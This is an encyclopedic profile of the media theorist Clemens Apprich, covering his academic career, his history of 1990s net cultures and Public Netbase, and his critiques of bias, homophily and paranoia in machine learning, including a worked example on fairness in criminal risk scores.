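# Clemens Apprich: career and writings, from the history of internet cultures to the theory of machine learning

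## Who is Clemens Apprich, and where has he worked?

Clemens Apprich is a media theorist. He joined the University of Applied Arts Vienna, known locally as the Angewandte, in 2021 as its professor of media theory and history. He also heads the Department of Media Theory and the Weibel Institute for Digital Cultures, and is the university's vice-rector for science, research and digitality.

Apprich came to artificial intelligence from the history of the internet. His book *Technotopia* (2017) is about net cultures, the groups of artists, activists and theorists who built and debated their own internet platforms, mainly in the 1990s. *Pattern Discrimination* (2019), written with Wendy Chun, Hito Steyerl and Florian Cramer, is about bias in data analysis. His media history of machine learning, *Errant Intelligence*, is forthcoming. According to his staff profile at the University of Applied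 Arts Vienna, he now works on the history of mathematics as a form of media, focusing on computing and machine learning.

### Media theory and machine learning

Media theory is the study of how technical means of storing, sending and processing information shape knowledge, culture and politics. A historian of newspapers might ask what they printed about an election, while a media theorist is more likely to ask how the daily printed page changed the idea of "news". At the University of Applied Arts Vienna, the subject covers photography, film, sound and video as well as the history of digital systems, and the department often looks for digital operations in older machines. Its example is the typewriter. A pen can make any mark, but each stroke of a typewriter key picks one character from a small fixed set, which is a digital operation even without a computer.

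Machine learning is a way of building programs without writing out the rules they follow. To filter junk mail, for example, a programmer could write a rule by hand that discards any message that mentions a lottery and comes from an unknown sender. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have sorted into junk and not junk. A training procedure then adjusts numbers inside the program until it sorts most of the messages the way people did.

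The handwritten version belongs to symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. Anyone who can read the rules can see why the program threw a message away, and can dispute the decision. But somebody has to think of every rule, and nobody knows how to write down the rules for tasks such as recognising a face.

Neural networks avoid that problem. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each of which has an adjustable number called its weight. Every unit adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by its weight, and passes on a result. During training, the procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. What the network has learned is stored in its weights. A large network has billions of them, and no single weight has a meaning a person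 could read. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from such connections rather than from rules. Not all machine learning uses neural networks, but today's chatbots do.

### Studies in Vienna, Bordeaux and Berlin

According to the Vienna profile, Apprich studied philosophy, political science, and cultural history and theory in Berlin, Bordeaux and Vienna. The profile does not match subjects to cities, but Leuphana University of Lüneburg, his employer for most of the 2010s, gave more detail in a May 2018 portrait, *Ohne eine kritische Reflexion der Digitalisierung laufen wir vorwärts*. According to the portrait, he studied philosophy, political science and history in Vienna and took his doctorate in Berlin in *Kulturwissenschaften*. The term is usually translated as "cultural studies", but the German discipline leans more towards history and philosophy than the British one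 does, and the Vienna profile's "cultural history and theory" is probably the same subject.

Apprich's doctorate is from Berlin, not from Lüneburg, where he worked for a long time. Leuphana's portrait of him gives no year for the doctorate, but its wording suggests that he finished it before he arrived there in 2011. His dissertation, on how the network society came about, later became a book. The university in Vienna lists his titles as "MMag. Dr."; in Austria, the doubled M means that he has two *Magister* degrees, which are roughly equivalent to master's degrees.

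As a student he was also a member of Public Netbase, a Viennese platform for critical net cultures, according to Monoskop's *Clemens Apprich*, an entry in a wiki on art and media. His early publications reflect that milieu. The list in his department profile, the University of Applied Arts Vienna's *Univ.-Prof. MMag. Dr. Clemens Apprich*, begins in 2008 with a call to protest against precarious working lives. In 2009 he published a small glossary of copyright law and interviews with the sociologist Saskia Sassen and the political theorists Chantal Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau, and in 2010 a review of two books on the student occupations of universities. Artificial intelligence first appears in a title in 2018.

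### Lüneburg, 2011 to 2018

In 2011 Apprich became a research associate at the Centre for Digital Cultures at Leuphana University of Lüneburg, near Hamburg. He helped to build up the centre, and Leuphana described that work in 2018 as ongoing. The centre brings together researchers who study digital technology as a cultural matter. Leuphana lists its finished projects as including studies of China's social credit system and scoring in the West, of blockchains, biohacking and anonymity, and of the digital infrastructure of public administration.

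Apprich's first project there was the Post-Media Lab, which ran from September 2011 to May 2014, according to Leuphana University of Lüneburg's research database. He worked on a second project, *Making Change*, from 2013 to 2015. In October 2014 he became a founding co-editor of *spheres*, a journal for digital cultures.

The universities give different dates for the start of his guest professorship. The Vienna profiles date the post to 2017–2018, while Leuphana's portrait of May 2018 lists him as guest professor at its Institute of Culture and Aesthetics of Digital Media from 1 April 2018. Leuphana's date is the better evidence for this appointment, because the university published it while he held the post and the summer semester at German universities starts on 1 April. Monoskop also gives 2017–2018, but in nearly the same words as the Vienna profiles, so it is hardly independent evidence.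 A separate guest appointment in 2017 would explain the difference, though Leuphana mentions none in the portrait.

The portrait also describes his teaching. In a seminar on the critique of artificial intelligence, students began with the text in which the mathematician Alan Turing asks whether machines can think. They then studied the technical and theoretical foundations, and finally the politics and economics. Apprich also asked them to name areas of life that they believed intelligent algorithms already pervaded. His example was the university's new building by the architect Daniel Libeskind, where sensors control windows, light and temperature without anyone inside having to notice. He said the exercise was meant to reveal what goes on in the "technological unconscious", his term for the assumptions and processes that operate in technology without the user noticing.

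By then his research had also turned to fake news and "post-truth", which he told Leuphana interested him as symptoms of a deeper crisis. For decades, he argued, television and radio had constructed a shared reality in the West, and that frame of reference disappeared once any individual or group could publish news. He saw the hopes of the 1990s and the troubles of the 2010s as two sides of the same development. His account of misinformation emphasizes the change of medium much more than who is lying. In July 2018 he received the Leuphana Research Award, an internal prize of the university.

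### Montréal and Groningen, 2018 to 2021

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, then paid for Apprich to spend a year in Canada through a postdoctoral fellowship in the humanities. Leuphana's database lists the fellowship under 2019, but the portrait shows that he already had it in May 2018, so the later date probably refers to the stay. He spent the year in Montréal as a visiting fellow at Concordia University's film school, the Mel Hoppenheim School of Cinema. Leuphana names his host as Concordia's Global Emergent Media Lab, a research group interested in media practices outside the West. Apprich wanted to look there for new accounts of how collectives use old and new media to make room for political action.

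He followed earlier exchanges between Leuphana and its partners in Montréal. They had held joint summer schools in 2016 and 2017 and a joint workshop on digitalisation in November 2017, and two Montréal researchers, Orit Halpern and Joshua Neves, had already been fellows in Lüneburg. The subject of his publications changed around this time. The department's list has a fellowship entry titled "Media & Paranoia" for 2018, and his first titles on artificial intelligence appeared that same year, including "Secret Agents", a psychoanalytic critique of AI and machine learning. "The Paranoid Machine" followed in 2020.

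Apprich was assistant professor of media studies at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands from 2020 to 2021. *Clemens Apprich*, a biography from that time on the website of transmediale, a Berlin festival for art and digital culture, gives his research topic as filter algorithms, the procedures that select what a user sees. Throughout this period he kept a permanent fellowship at the Centre for Digital Cultures. He was also connected to what is now the Digital Democracies Institute, which his co-author Wendy Chun directs at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver. Both connections continued after he left Groningen.

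### The chair in Vienna and the Weibel Institute

Apprich began his professorship in Vienna with a block seminar in the summer semester, according to the University of Applied Arts Vienna's course announcement, *Pattern Discrimination*. The seminar took its subject and title from the book he had written with Chun, Steyerl and Cramer. His department is part of the university's institute for fine arts and media art. It supervises doctoral projects and opens its courses to all students at the university, most of whom are studying to become artists, designers or architects. The department is in the former Postal Savings Bank in the centre of Vienna, as are a coding lab and the Weibel Institute.

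The institute's longer name is the Peter Weibel Research Institute for Digital Cultures. Weibel, who died in 2023, was an Austrian media artist, curator and theorist. The institute grew out of his archive, which researchers can use there, along with a library. The institute's own description, University of Applied Arts Vienna's *Weibel Institute for Digital Cultures*, places it in a Viennese tradition of work on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), net cultures and media art. The institute invites scholars, students, artists and activists.

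The description is also openly political. The institute wants to get beyond "data positivism", roughly the belief that data simply record how things are. In a second text under the same title, the University of Applied Arts Vienna adds that the institute examines the colonial origins of digital technologies. These are descriptions of its programme, not its results. The public mostly sees the institute's events. It runs fellowships and a lecture series, the Weibel Lectures, and combined the two in December 2025 in an evening on the languages of AI, announced by the Angewandte Interdisciplinary Lab's *artificial present*. M. Beatrice Fazi, a fellow of the institute, talked with Anna Longo, and Dario Sanfilippo gave a sound performance.

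### Vice-rector since 2023

The council of the University of Applied Arts Vienna elected Apprich vice-rector for research and digitality on 21 June 2023. Petra Schaper Rinkel, then the incoming rector, had proposed him and two colleagues, one for teaching and one for infrastructure. His term runs from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2027, according to the university's official gazette, *Mitteilungsblatt 26* (2023). The university inaugurated Schaper Rinkel on 2 October 2023, and she presented her team the same day, according to its annual report, *Wissensbilanz 2023*.

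She did not serve the whole term. In July 2025 the university confirmed the election of Ulrike Kuch as the next rector, to start that autumn, according to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Dr. Ulrike Kuch Appointed Rector at the University of Applied Arts Vienna* (2025). Apprich's office continued under a longer name. It was "Research and Digitality" in University of Applied Arts Vienna's *Organisational Diagram* (2025), from June of that year, and "Science, Research and Digitality", one of four vice-rectorates, in University of Applied Arts Vienna's *Organisational Diagram* (2026), from the following spring. He still held the office on 4 December 2026, when the university quoted him under the new title in a press release, APA-OTS's *Kunst und Gestaltung in der Grundlagenforschung* (2026). It is unclear whether he is serving out the term that began in 2023 or began a new one under Kuch.

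The job covers the university's research strategy and digital development. His responsibilities, listed in the University of Applied Arts Vienna's *Vice-Rector for Science, Research and Digitality*, are the support office for art and research, the library, the central computing service, the university's information systems and admissions to doctoral study. He also stands in for the rector.

"Digitality" is an unusual word for the title of a management post. Apprich had explained what he means by it five years earlier, in the Leuphana portrait. He said that digitalisation always tries to make progress, while digitality means stopping to think about what has happened so far. By that definition, a good part of his office is digitalisation, since the work includes keeping the servers running and improving the software.

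The press release of December 2026 announced five new projects funded by the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), the country's main public funder of basic research. They bring the Angewandte about 1.57 million euros, or about 3.09 million counting the whole budget of a doctoral programme shared with Vienna's university of music and performing arts. Apprich's own comment was about a different grant, the Angewandte's first from the European Research Council. It provides about 2.27 million euros over five years for Yun Liu's work on predicting how archive materials age as the climate changes. Liu's project moved to Vienna from KU Leuven in Belgium, so the Angewandte gained the grant by recruitment.

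Apprich is also a member of the FWF's delegate assembly, to which universities and other research institutions send representatives. A separate board, the *Kuratorium*, approved the five projects; the assembly does not award grants. He reviews proposals for the German and Swiss national research funders, and manuscripts for journals such as *Big Data & Society* and *New Media & Society*.

He is one of the editors of "In Search of Media", a book series from the University of Minnesota Press and meson press, the two publishers of *Pattern Discrimination*. The department's list of his awards and grants also includes the Prix Ars Electronica, an Austrian media art competition, for 2024 and 2025. The entries don't name a work or a role, so they may refer to something other than winning a prize, such as serving on a jury.

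## What did he argue about the internet cultures of the 1990s?

Apprich argues that social media are based on ideas that artists, activists and small internet providers developed in the 1990s. User-generated content and platforms that depend on participation already existed then, at least in outline. Much of the technology later became reality, but the political hopes that went with it did not. He made this case in his dissertation and the books that came out of it. He knew some of this history first-hand, as a student member of Public Netbase in Vienna.

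### Public Netbase

Konrad Becker and Francisco de Sousa Webber launched the Institute for New Culture Technologies, or t0, in 1994. Its first server ran on the mainframe of Vienna's general hospital. The institute soon moved to the complex in the city centre that later became the MuseumsQuartier, and took the name Public Netbase there. It gave about a thousand art and culture projects cheap internet access and held workshops and conferences on how the new networks might affect society.

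Apprich tells the history of Public Netbase, much of it conflict, in *Upload Dissident Culture* (2010). In 1998 the right-wing Freedom Party attacked the platform over a feminist project, "sex.net". Two years later the party joined the national government, and Public Netbase hosted most of the online projects that opposed the new coalition. The government cut the platform's subsidy and then ended it. In April 2000 the management of the MuseumsQuartier, which was planning a huge reconstruction, told the group to leave within about a year and offered it no other rooms.

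The group responded with art. For the reopening of the MuseumsQuartier in June 2001, it wanted to project text messages from the public onto the baroque façades. The general manager cancelled the group's part in the festivities, so the group put up an army tent there behind sandbags, tank traps and barbed wire. Apprich dates the eviction to early 2002, although he recounts it after another protest tent, from September 2002. He describes that tent as a demand to be let back in, so the eviction probably came first.

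Public Netbase then turned to Karlsplatz, a busy traffic junction that was due to become an "art space". In autumn 2003, with the Italian artists' collective 0100101110101101.org, it put a glass pavilion there for four weeks and announced that the square would soon be "Nikeplatz", with a 36-metre monument shaped like the company's logo. Nike sued for 78,000 euros, according to Apprich. In May 2004 the group and the Slovene artist Marko Peljhan presented a drone system that demonstrators could use to watch the police. The drones were fictional, but the interior minister still replied that state surveillance did not give citizens the right to conduct their own. At the beginning of 2006 the City of Vienna stopped funding the group's basic activities, which brought the group to an end.

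Apprich interprets all this using the work of the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that democracy needs open conflict between opponents, and that what passes for common sense is the temporary victory of one side, its "hegemony". For Apprich, critical media work therefore has to break up the current common sense and put together a different one. The Nike hoax did the first of these well. For a month, people had to ask why a company should not own a square, given how much public space companies already occupied.

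By his own account, the second job went badly. Karlsplatz became Austria's first "protection zone", a police measure against the local drug scene, instead of a base for critical culture. Apprich attributes the group's loss of funding to its dissident stance. That is plausible for the national government but less obvious for the city, which had given Public Netbase an award in 2000 and later proposed a compromise over its rooms. He was writing as a former member still affiliated with the parent institute, so a historian would also want the city's account. He had already told the story of these conflicts in *Intermission at the Combat Zone* (2008), a chapter in a book about the platform.

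In the article, he also takes up a more general worry from the sociologist Manuel Castells, that a network can drop the points that do not fit or absorb dissent into its own workings. The technology that raised hopes of more democracy in the 1990s could then also undermine it.

### One argument, two books

In *Vernetzt* ("Networked", 2015), the published version of his dissertation, Apprich examines how the network became the standard way to picture society.

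*Vernetzt* has three parts, on the media debate, the network society and what Apprich calls the "transindividual". According to Said El Mtouni's review, *Verfangen im Netz* (2016), the book begins in 1985 with *Les Immatériaux*, an exhibition by the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, and moves on to the German media theory of the late 1980s. Friedrich Kittler, Peter Weibel and others in that school were interested in how media set the conditions for what people can think and do, an approach that leaves individuals little room to act.

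Net criticism was a response to this. Its supporters in cities such as Vienna, Berlin, Amsterdam and London wanted to help shape the networks as well as think about them, and they demanded access for everyone. They opposed the "Californian ideology", a term Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron coined in 1995 for a combination of the hippie spirit and Silicon Valley's business drive. Followers of that ideology trusted technology to set people free, but the European critics thought somebody would have to fight for that freedom.

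In the third part Apprich turns to "scale-free networks", a model from network science in which most points have only a few connections and a handful have very many. The usual explanation is that newcomers tend to link to points that already have many links, so an early lead keeps growing. The model matters to his argument because it shows how a network without a centre can still be very unequal, even though nobody chooses its hubs. El Mtouni reports that Apprich connects the model with state control and commercial profit, both of which could now draw on activity that users experienced as freedom.

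Apprich's solution is the transindividual. A person belongs to several networks at once and is formed by all of them, so no single one has to define who that person is. Apprich sees in this the possibility of a subjectivity that is collective from the start. The idea is attractive, but belonging to several networks offers little escape if the same company owns most of them.

*Technotopia* (2017) is very probably the English version of the same book. The two publishers' summaries are nearly identical, and *Technotopia* credits a translator, Aileen Derieg. The chapters also run in parallel, with "Netzkulturen" corresponding to "Net Cultures", "Stadt im Netz" (city in the net) to "Digital Urbanism", and "Kollektivität" to "Transindividuality". Between the two editions, Apprich, Magdalena Freudenschuss and Adnan Hadziselimovic presented the German book at the transmediale festival in Berlin on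 6 February 2016. In its announcement, *Book Launch*, the Berlin arts centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW) already gave the book an English title, "Networked – A Media Genealogy of the Network Society". The English edition added the new title and a foreword by Geert Lovink (2017). Lovink, a Dutch media theorist, was part of the scene the book describes and had championed critical net cultures since the mid-1990s.

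### Media genealogy and the digital city

Media genealogy is Apprich's method of tracing present media practices back to earlier and partly abandoned ones. Apprich and Götz Bachmann (2017), in *Media Genealogy*, compare it to a family tree that branches both towards the ancestors and towards the descendants. A genealogy of social media would include practices that left no successors, because they show that social media could have developed differently. A conventional history might go straight from the first online forums to Facebook.

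Apprich and Bachmann list three traits of their genealogy. The first is the tree with its many lines. The second is a mix of theories and methods for following influences that run both ways. The third is an intuitive "swimming" through the past and back to the present. This is the hardest to defend as a method, since another researcher could study the same past and identify different ancestors. Apprich and Bachmann partly accept this, because they make the investigator's own position part of what the genealogy examines.

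Apprich had already worked this way in *Teilen und Herrschen* (2011), one of two articles he published that year on the "digital city", an early online community modelled on a town. The title plays on the German for "divide and rule", since *teilen* means both "to divide" and "to share". He starts in the present, with Facebook and sharing as a business model, and asks where the practice came from.

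One line in the history of digital cities goes back to Cleveland, Ohio, where Tom Grundner started an electronic mailbox for health questions in 1986. It soon grew to cover other topics, which its text menus organized as a town with a post office, a public square, a hospital and a house for artists. Groups in Amsterdam, Milan, Vienna and Berlin later built digital cities of their own.

Berlin's Internationale Stadt opened on 1 January 1995. Its founders came from an art project that had put chat terminals in East Berlin techno clubs, and they took over their internet provider's equipment when the firm dissolved. Each of the roughly 300 "residents" had a password-protected area with a mailbox and room for a diary, and chose what to show the public. Groups could edit the same pages from different places. It bothered the founders that the web was then mainly for reading, so they programmed one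 of the first web chats and a form that let residents write their own pages. Most of these features are now familiar from social media.

Most of the digital cities closed as commercial companies took over the business of selling internet access. Apprich also quotes one of the Berlin founders, Joachim Blank, who admitted that most users had no interest in the local side of the project. The article gives more weight to the commercial takeover than to this lack of interest. But if Blank was right, a digital city with secure funding might still have struggled to become the democratic meeting place its founders had in mind.

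Apprich ends by returning to the present, where sharing on a social network mostly means working on one's own profile rather than taking part in a common project, as it did in the digital city. A post has little value until other people see it, so users have to keep contributing, and the company collects the data and sells what it learns. Apprich sees this as more than a theft of the original idea. The founders in Berlin wanted a community that would regulate itself, but the operators first had to program the rules of self-regulation, so the line between running your own affairs and having someone else run them was unclear from the beginning. This is the article's best point, because it explains how a hopeful design could become a controlling one without anybody reversing it.

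He is less convincing on cause and effect. He writes that the digital cities set off a first boom of the web, but communities like the one in Berlin, with its 300 residents, seem too small to have done that. The features he describes show that the Berlin group anticipated social media. To show that later companies learned from it, he would need to trace people, code or documents from the group to those companies, which the article does not do.

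El Mtouni did not raise this problem in his review of *Vernetzt*. He praised the book's plain language and its use of examples, such as the digital cities, to make a difficult subject easier to grasp, and he recommended it to anyone interested in the internet. He also credited Apprich with proposing alternatives, though they are general as he reports them: understand technical progress as both human and technological, and learn from the 1990s. A second German reviewer that year objected that hackers, Edward Snowden, Julian Assange and the Anonymous movement hardly appear, because Apprich thinks mostly in terms of a civic society. The objection is fair to the book, but Apprich had dealt with some of this elsewhere. The 2010 article has a passage on "hacktivism" that covers virtual sit-ins and attacks that overload a website.

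### The projects in Lüneburg

In Lüneburg, Apprich helped draw attention to the older net cultures and tried to continue some of their habits. With the media theorist Felix Stalder, he edited *Vergessene Zukunft* ("forgotten future"), a collection on radical net cultures in Europe, published in January 2012. Leuphana's database lists Apprich and Oliver Lerone Schultz as staff of the Post-Media Lab, which Ulf Wuggenig led. The lab's name goes back to the French psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who hoped that groups of people would take control of the media. According to Monoskop, Apprich also co-edited a series of "post-media" books with the London publisher Mute from 2012 to 2014.

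The journal *spheres*, which began in 2014 and covers the commercial internet, is the longest-lasting of these projects. Armin Beverungen, Laura Hille, Randi Heinrichs, Inga Luchs and others have edited it with him. According to its *Site Notice*, it is an open, peer-reviewed web journal, and anyone may copy and share its articles but not sell or alter them. It had the kind of outside funding that Public Netbase had lost. The Dutch development organisation Hivos and an EU programme for the Lüneburg region paid for part of it, and the Volkswagen Foundation supported it later.

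The Hivos money came through the *Making Change* project. The project's name also appears in the title of a report in *spheres* on a workshop held in Bogotá in February 2015. Participants discussed the work of anthropologist Tania Pérez-Bustos, who connects *la red*, the Spanish word for network, with weaving. Apprich brought this up years later as a reminder that the history of networks looks different from Latin America. It is also a gentle criticism of his own books, whose digital cities are nearly all European.

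### From networks to machine learning

He made that remark in August 2019, in a conversation in Berlin that Apprich, Dragona, Lovink and colleagues (2020) published in *The Eternal Network*, a volume for the transmediale festival. Apprich argued that networks were still relevant, although by then people who wrote about the internet talked mostly about platforms, and "network" sounded like a word from the 1990s. Platforms still make their money from network analysis, he said, and so do most applications of machine learning. His example was the recommendation system, which is based on the assumption that you will like what people similar to you like. This technique, called collaborative filtering, dates from the early 1990s, when researchers used it to sort e-mail and the messages on Usenet, the discussion system where many net cultures began.

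As with the digital city, Apprich wanted to show that networks could be organized differently from how they are now. In an essay in the same volume, he looks for support in the internet's own rules for sending data. One protocol, TCP, sets up a connection first and makes sure that everything arrives. Another, UDP, sends data without these steps, so some may get lost, but it suits voice calls and video. Apprich takes UDP as evidence that the internet has never been only a system of control. But engineers choose between the two for speed and reliability, and UDP evidently suits a very large platform too, since Google, as Apprich himself notes, designed a newer protocol, QUIC, on top of it.

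He was also less worried than many critics about the supposed secrecy of machine learning. He said that neural networks are accessible, and that people in the arts, media studies and activism could take Google's crash course and experiment with its free software. Daphne Dragona, a curator in the same conversation, objected that people who buy a voice assistant still do not learn what happens to the recordings. Both are right, since a course can explain how such a system learns but not what a company does with its customers' data.

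## Why does he say that machine learning discriminates?

Apprich argues that a program can find patterns in data only after someone has decided what counts as a pattern, and that these decisions bring in society's ideas about race, gender and class. The program then repeats those ideas, and people assume the result is neutral because a machine produced it. He made this argument in 2018, in a book with three co-authors and in two articles of his own.

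The book is *Pattern Discrimination*, which has 124 pages. Its publisher, meson press, gives the year as 2018, while the University of Applied Arts Vienna dates it to 1 March 2019, probably because the American print edition came out later. Apprich wrote the introduction and the last of the four essays.

The artist Hito Steyerl wrote the first chapter, "A Sea of Data". She compares data analysts to the citizens of ancient Greece, who heard the words of wealthy local men as speech and those of women, slaves and foreigners as noise. She also sees something creative in misreading a pattern, as when the singer George Michael turned his arrest in a public toilet into a dance video.

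In "Crapularity Hermeneutics", Florian Cramer, who taught visual culture in Rotterdam, argues that all data analysis involves interpretation, though analysts rarely admit it. He doubts that machines will soon understand the world as it is, and expects people to simplify it for them instead, for example by putting barcodes on every car.

Wendy Chun's essay "Queerying Homophily" is about the assumption in network science that people naturally bond with others like themselves. According to a review by Ulrike Wirth (2020), Chun wants critics to take over network science rather than reject it, and to try different assumptions, such as networks that depend on conflict and difference.

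### From signal to verdict

Apprich starts with the word "discriminate", which comes from a Latin verb meaning "to separate". The sense of treating people unfairly became common only in the late nineteenth century. Computer scientists kept the older sense, and use "pattern discrimination" to mean separating information from the rest of the data. The book's thesis is that the two senses are connected in practice.

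A machine that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones discriminates in the old sense of telling things apart, without treating anyone unfairly. So the shared word doesn't prove that machine learning is unfair. Apprich accepts this, since he grants at the end of the book that filtering is part of all cognition, human or not. He therefore has to show how filtering becomes unfair.

The argument begins with the problem of finding a signal in data. Steyerl quotes a columnist on the internal website of the NSA, an American intelligence agency, who complained of drowning in data without "a drop of information". Collecting more data would not have helped, because somebody first had to decide what the agency was looking for.

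Analysts decide what counts as noise using the beliefs they already have about people. Steyerl's example is a team from the consulting firm Booz Allen studying the customers of a luxury hotel chain. The data showed that 17-year-olds from a wealthy Middle Eastern country were frequent guests. The team thought this was impossible and treated the correct records as errors. Steyerl attributes the mistake to race, arguing that rich brown teenagers did not fit the analysts' picture of the world. The quotation she gives supports a simpler reading, in which the analysts doubted that any 17-year-old regularly stays in luxury hotels. On either reading, they dismissed the data because it contradicted their expectations.

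Finally, the result looks objective. Cramer describes a neural network, trained on news articles, that completed the analogy "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse", and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Cramer blames the articles, the algorithm for treating them as unbiased fact, and the users for trusting the answers. Apprich's argument relies heavily on that trust. A rejected loan applicant can more easily suspect a bank clerk of prejudice than a credit score, because the score seems to have no author.

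### What counts as a fair score

The book's strongest evidence is in Cramer's essay, which cites an investigation by ProPublica, an American news organisation. Its journalists examined the risk scores that software had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Only 20% of the people the software predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. The software also wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

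A gap like this is a warning sign, but it does not by itself show that the software treats equal cases unequally. An invented example has two groups of 100 people. In both groups, 60% of those marked "high risk" later commit an offence, as do 10% of those marked "low risk".

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk | 60 | 20 |
| High risk, and commit an offence | 36 | 12 |
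| Marked low risk | 40 | 80 |
| Low risk, and commit an offence | 4 | 8 |
| Commit no offence | 60 | 80 |
| Commit no offence, but marked high risk | 24 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be marked "high risk" as one in the second. The maker of this score could still call it fair, because people with the same mark offend at the same rate in both groups. When the groups' overall rates of offending differ, a two-level score with this property will always mark harmless people "high risk" more often in one group than in the other, unless "high risk" is never wrong.

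So statistics cannot settle which kind of fairness a court should want. This supports Apprich's claim, made to Leuphana University of Lüneburg in 2018, that bias can only be tackled politically. The figures that go into the score are also open to dispute. Police records show whom the police caught, and Cramer cites the researcher Kate Crawford on how software sends more patrols to poor, non-white neighbourhoods that the police already watch closely. More patrols there lead to more recorded crime, which then seems to justify the patrols. But "only" is too strong, because engineers can do a good deal to meet a standard of fairness once a society has chosen one. Apprich's own later remedy, that designers should state their prior assumptions openly, is also partly technical.

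In the same interview he conceded, as critics of algorithms often don't, that bias was hidden inside institutions in the age of mass media but is now in the code and therefore demonstrable. He is right that it can be measured, but people often do this without reading the code. The company behind the Florida scores kept its algorithm secret, so ProPublica compared the scores with what people later did. A neural network's code would reveal little anyway, since what the network has learned is in its weights.

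All these cases date from 2017 or earlier. They show that such systems could discriminate, but not how biased today's models are.

### Homophily, or why Ana gets film C

Homophily, the assumption that similar people connect and want similar things, is the idea behind collaborative filtering.

In another invented example, Ana likes films A and B, Ben likes A, B and C, and Cara likes B, D and E. The system compares two people by dividing the number of films they both like by the number that at least one of them likes. Ana and Ben share two films out of three, so their overlap is 2/3. Ana and Cara share one out of four, so theirs is 1/4. Ben is the closer match, so the system recommends film C to Ana, which he likes and she hasn't seen.

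This calculation uses no data on gender, race or income. According to Wirth, Chun argues that a program that sorts people by what they do can still separate these groups, because behaviour already reflects such differences. Chun also objects to treating the result as a natural preference. People who mostly have friends of their own race may have chosen them, but housing and schools may also have kept people of other races away. A system that bases recommendations on this history helps to prolong it.

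In the Leuphana interview, Apprich proposed the opposite, heterophilic search engines, which would show people what the algorithm predicts they would not expect. Such a system would offer Ana D or E, films that nobody like her watches, which could make her recommendations less narrow.

It would leave a lot unchanged. The company would still need a record of Ana's tastes to know what would surprise her, so it would collect just as much data about her. It would also still choose for her. And users can differ from Ana in many ways. Cara shares one film with her, but a user who shares none is even more different, and that person's favourites might bore her. The designers would have to decide which differences are worth showing, the same kind of decision Apprich criticises in existing filters.

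The proposal is weakest outside entertainment. Apprich mentions decision aids for courts and the police alongside Amazon, Google and Netflix, and says that all of them show users what they already suspected. But a defendant gains nothing from a risk score that surprises the judge. He needs an accurate score and some way to challenge it.

### "Data Paranoia"

Apprich's own essay in the book, "Data Paranoia", is about the larger problem of why facts no longer seem to settle political arguments. He begins with the French philosopher Michel Serres's interpretation of Hermes, the messenger of the Greek gods. A messenger who draws attention to himself gets in the way of the message, so communication works best when people forget he is there. Apprich thinks algorithms work the same way. Someone who opens a news feed sees the stories but not the procedure that picked them.

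This makes people suspicious, and Apprich doesn't think they are being foolish. He follows the art theorist Boris Groys, who holds that suspicion is part of using any medium, because the audience sees only the surface and has to guess what is behind it. People also suspected television of manipulating them. But Apprich thinks television provided a shared reality, which has now been lost because social media sort the news by each user's supposed preferences.

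Apprich uses the weather forecast to distinguish data, information and knowledge. A measuring station produces rows of digits, which are data. The Celsius scale turns them into a temperature, which is information. Knowledge also requires a shared understanding of what the information is good for. Viewers know that forecasts are often wrong, yet nobody holds the weather service to account for a mistaken one. Apprich thinks that politics has lost this kind of agreement. One of his examples is the Brexit campaign's claim that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week. He writes that the claim was false, but that exposing such lies did little harm to the people who told them.

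Apprich uses paranoia to describe how people respond. He draws on the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad, who divided the onset of a delusion into stages. At first the patient feels that something is going on but can't say what, rather like stage fright. Then unrelated things suddenly seem connected, which Conrad called apophenia. In the last stage everything seems to revolve around the patient, and the delusion can no longer be corrected. Apprich also gives a shorter version, in which a shared order collapses and the delusion puts another in its place, so that paranoia is partly an attempt at self-healing. He admits in a note that he has adapted Conrad's scheme to suit his argument, so it is better read as an analogy than as psychiatry.

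He then applies it to Germany in 2018. He argues that the far right no longer tried to correct the mainstream media but built its own, with its own truth. He calls this process a "paranoid thinking machine" because it fills the gap left by the lost common order with new meaning, which at that time was mostly hate. He asks whether the same machine could serve better ends. He supports tools against online harassment in the short run, and hopes that artists and other groups will eventually try out new forms of common life.

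The essay explains the appeal of conspiracy theories better than it explains discrimination. A credit score can treat someone unfairly even in a country where everybody agrees on the facts, and a society can share a common order that is itself racist. Apprich knows this, and says in a note that the public sphere was always contested, so it is unclear how much restoring a common order would help the people the old one excluded. He also gives no measurements of how far audiences have drifted apart.

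Both reviewers found that the essays overlap. Wirth still reads the book sympathetically, as a critique of the ideology of platform capitalism that does not give in to defeatism. Nicola Bozzi, in *‘Pattern Discrimination’, by Apprich, Chun, Cramer & Steyerl*, thinks it makes a convincing case against the "end of theory", the claim that enough data makes theories unnecessary. Bozzi would have liked chapters on actual artistic or cultural experiments. Apprich's essay could have used such an example, because his long-term hopes depend on these experiments and he describes none in detail.

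### The technological unconscious

In *Secret Agents* (2018), Apprich applies psychoanalysis to AI. He objects to the idea that intelligence only requires connecting enough artificial neurons. Doctors in the late nineteenth century had already tried to explain the mind by studying the brain, but Sigmund Freud came to describe the mind as an apparatus that develops through contact with the outside world. The French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan added that the unconscious is structured like a language. People learn to speak with words they didn't invent, and those words shape what they can think.

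Apprich applies this to machines. A neural network also takes in a language that others made, and it picks up their stereotypes along with their grammar. His evidence is a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who found human-like biases in what programs learn from ordinary text. He also thinks the contrast between symbolic AI and neural networks is exaggerated, since both run on computers that manipulate signs.

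His attack on brain-based thinking is less effective. He concedes in a note that nobody in the field seriously claims to rebuild the human brain, so his criticism applies more to how people talk about neural networks than to how the networks work.

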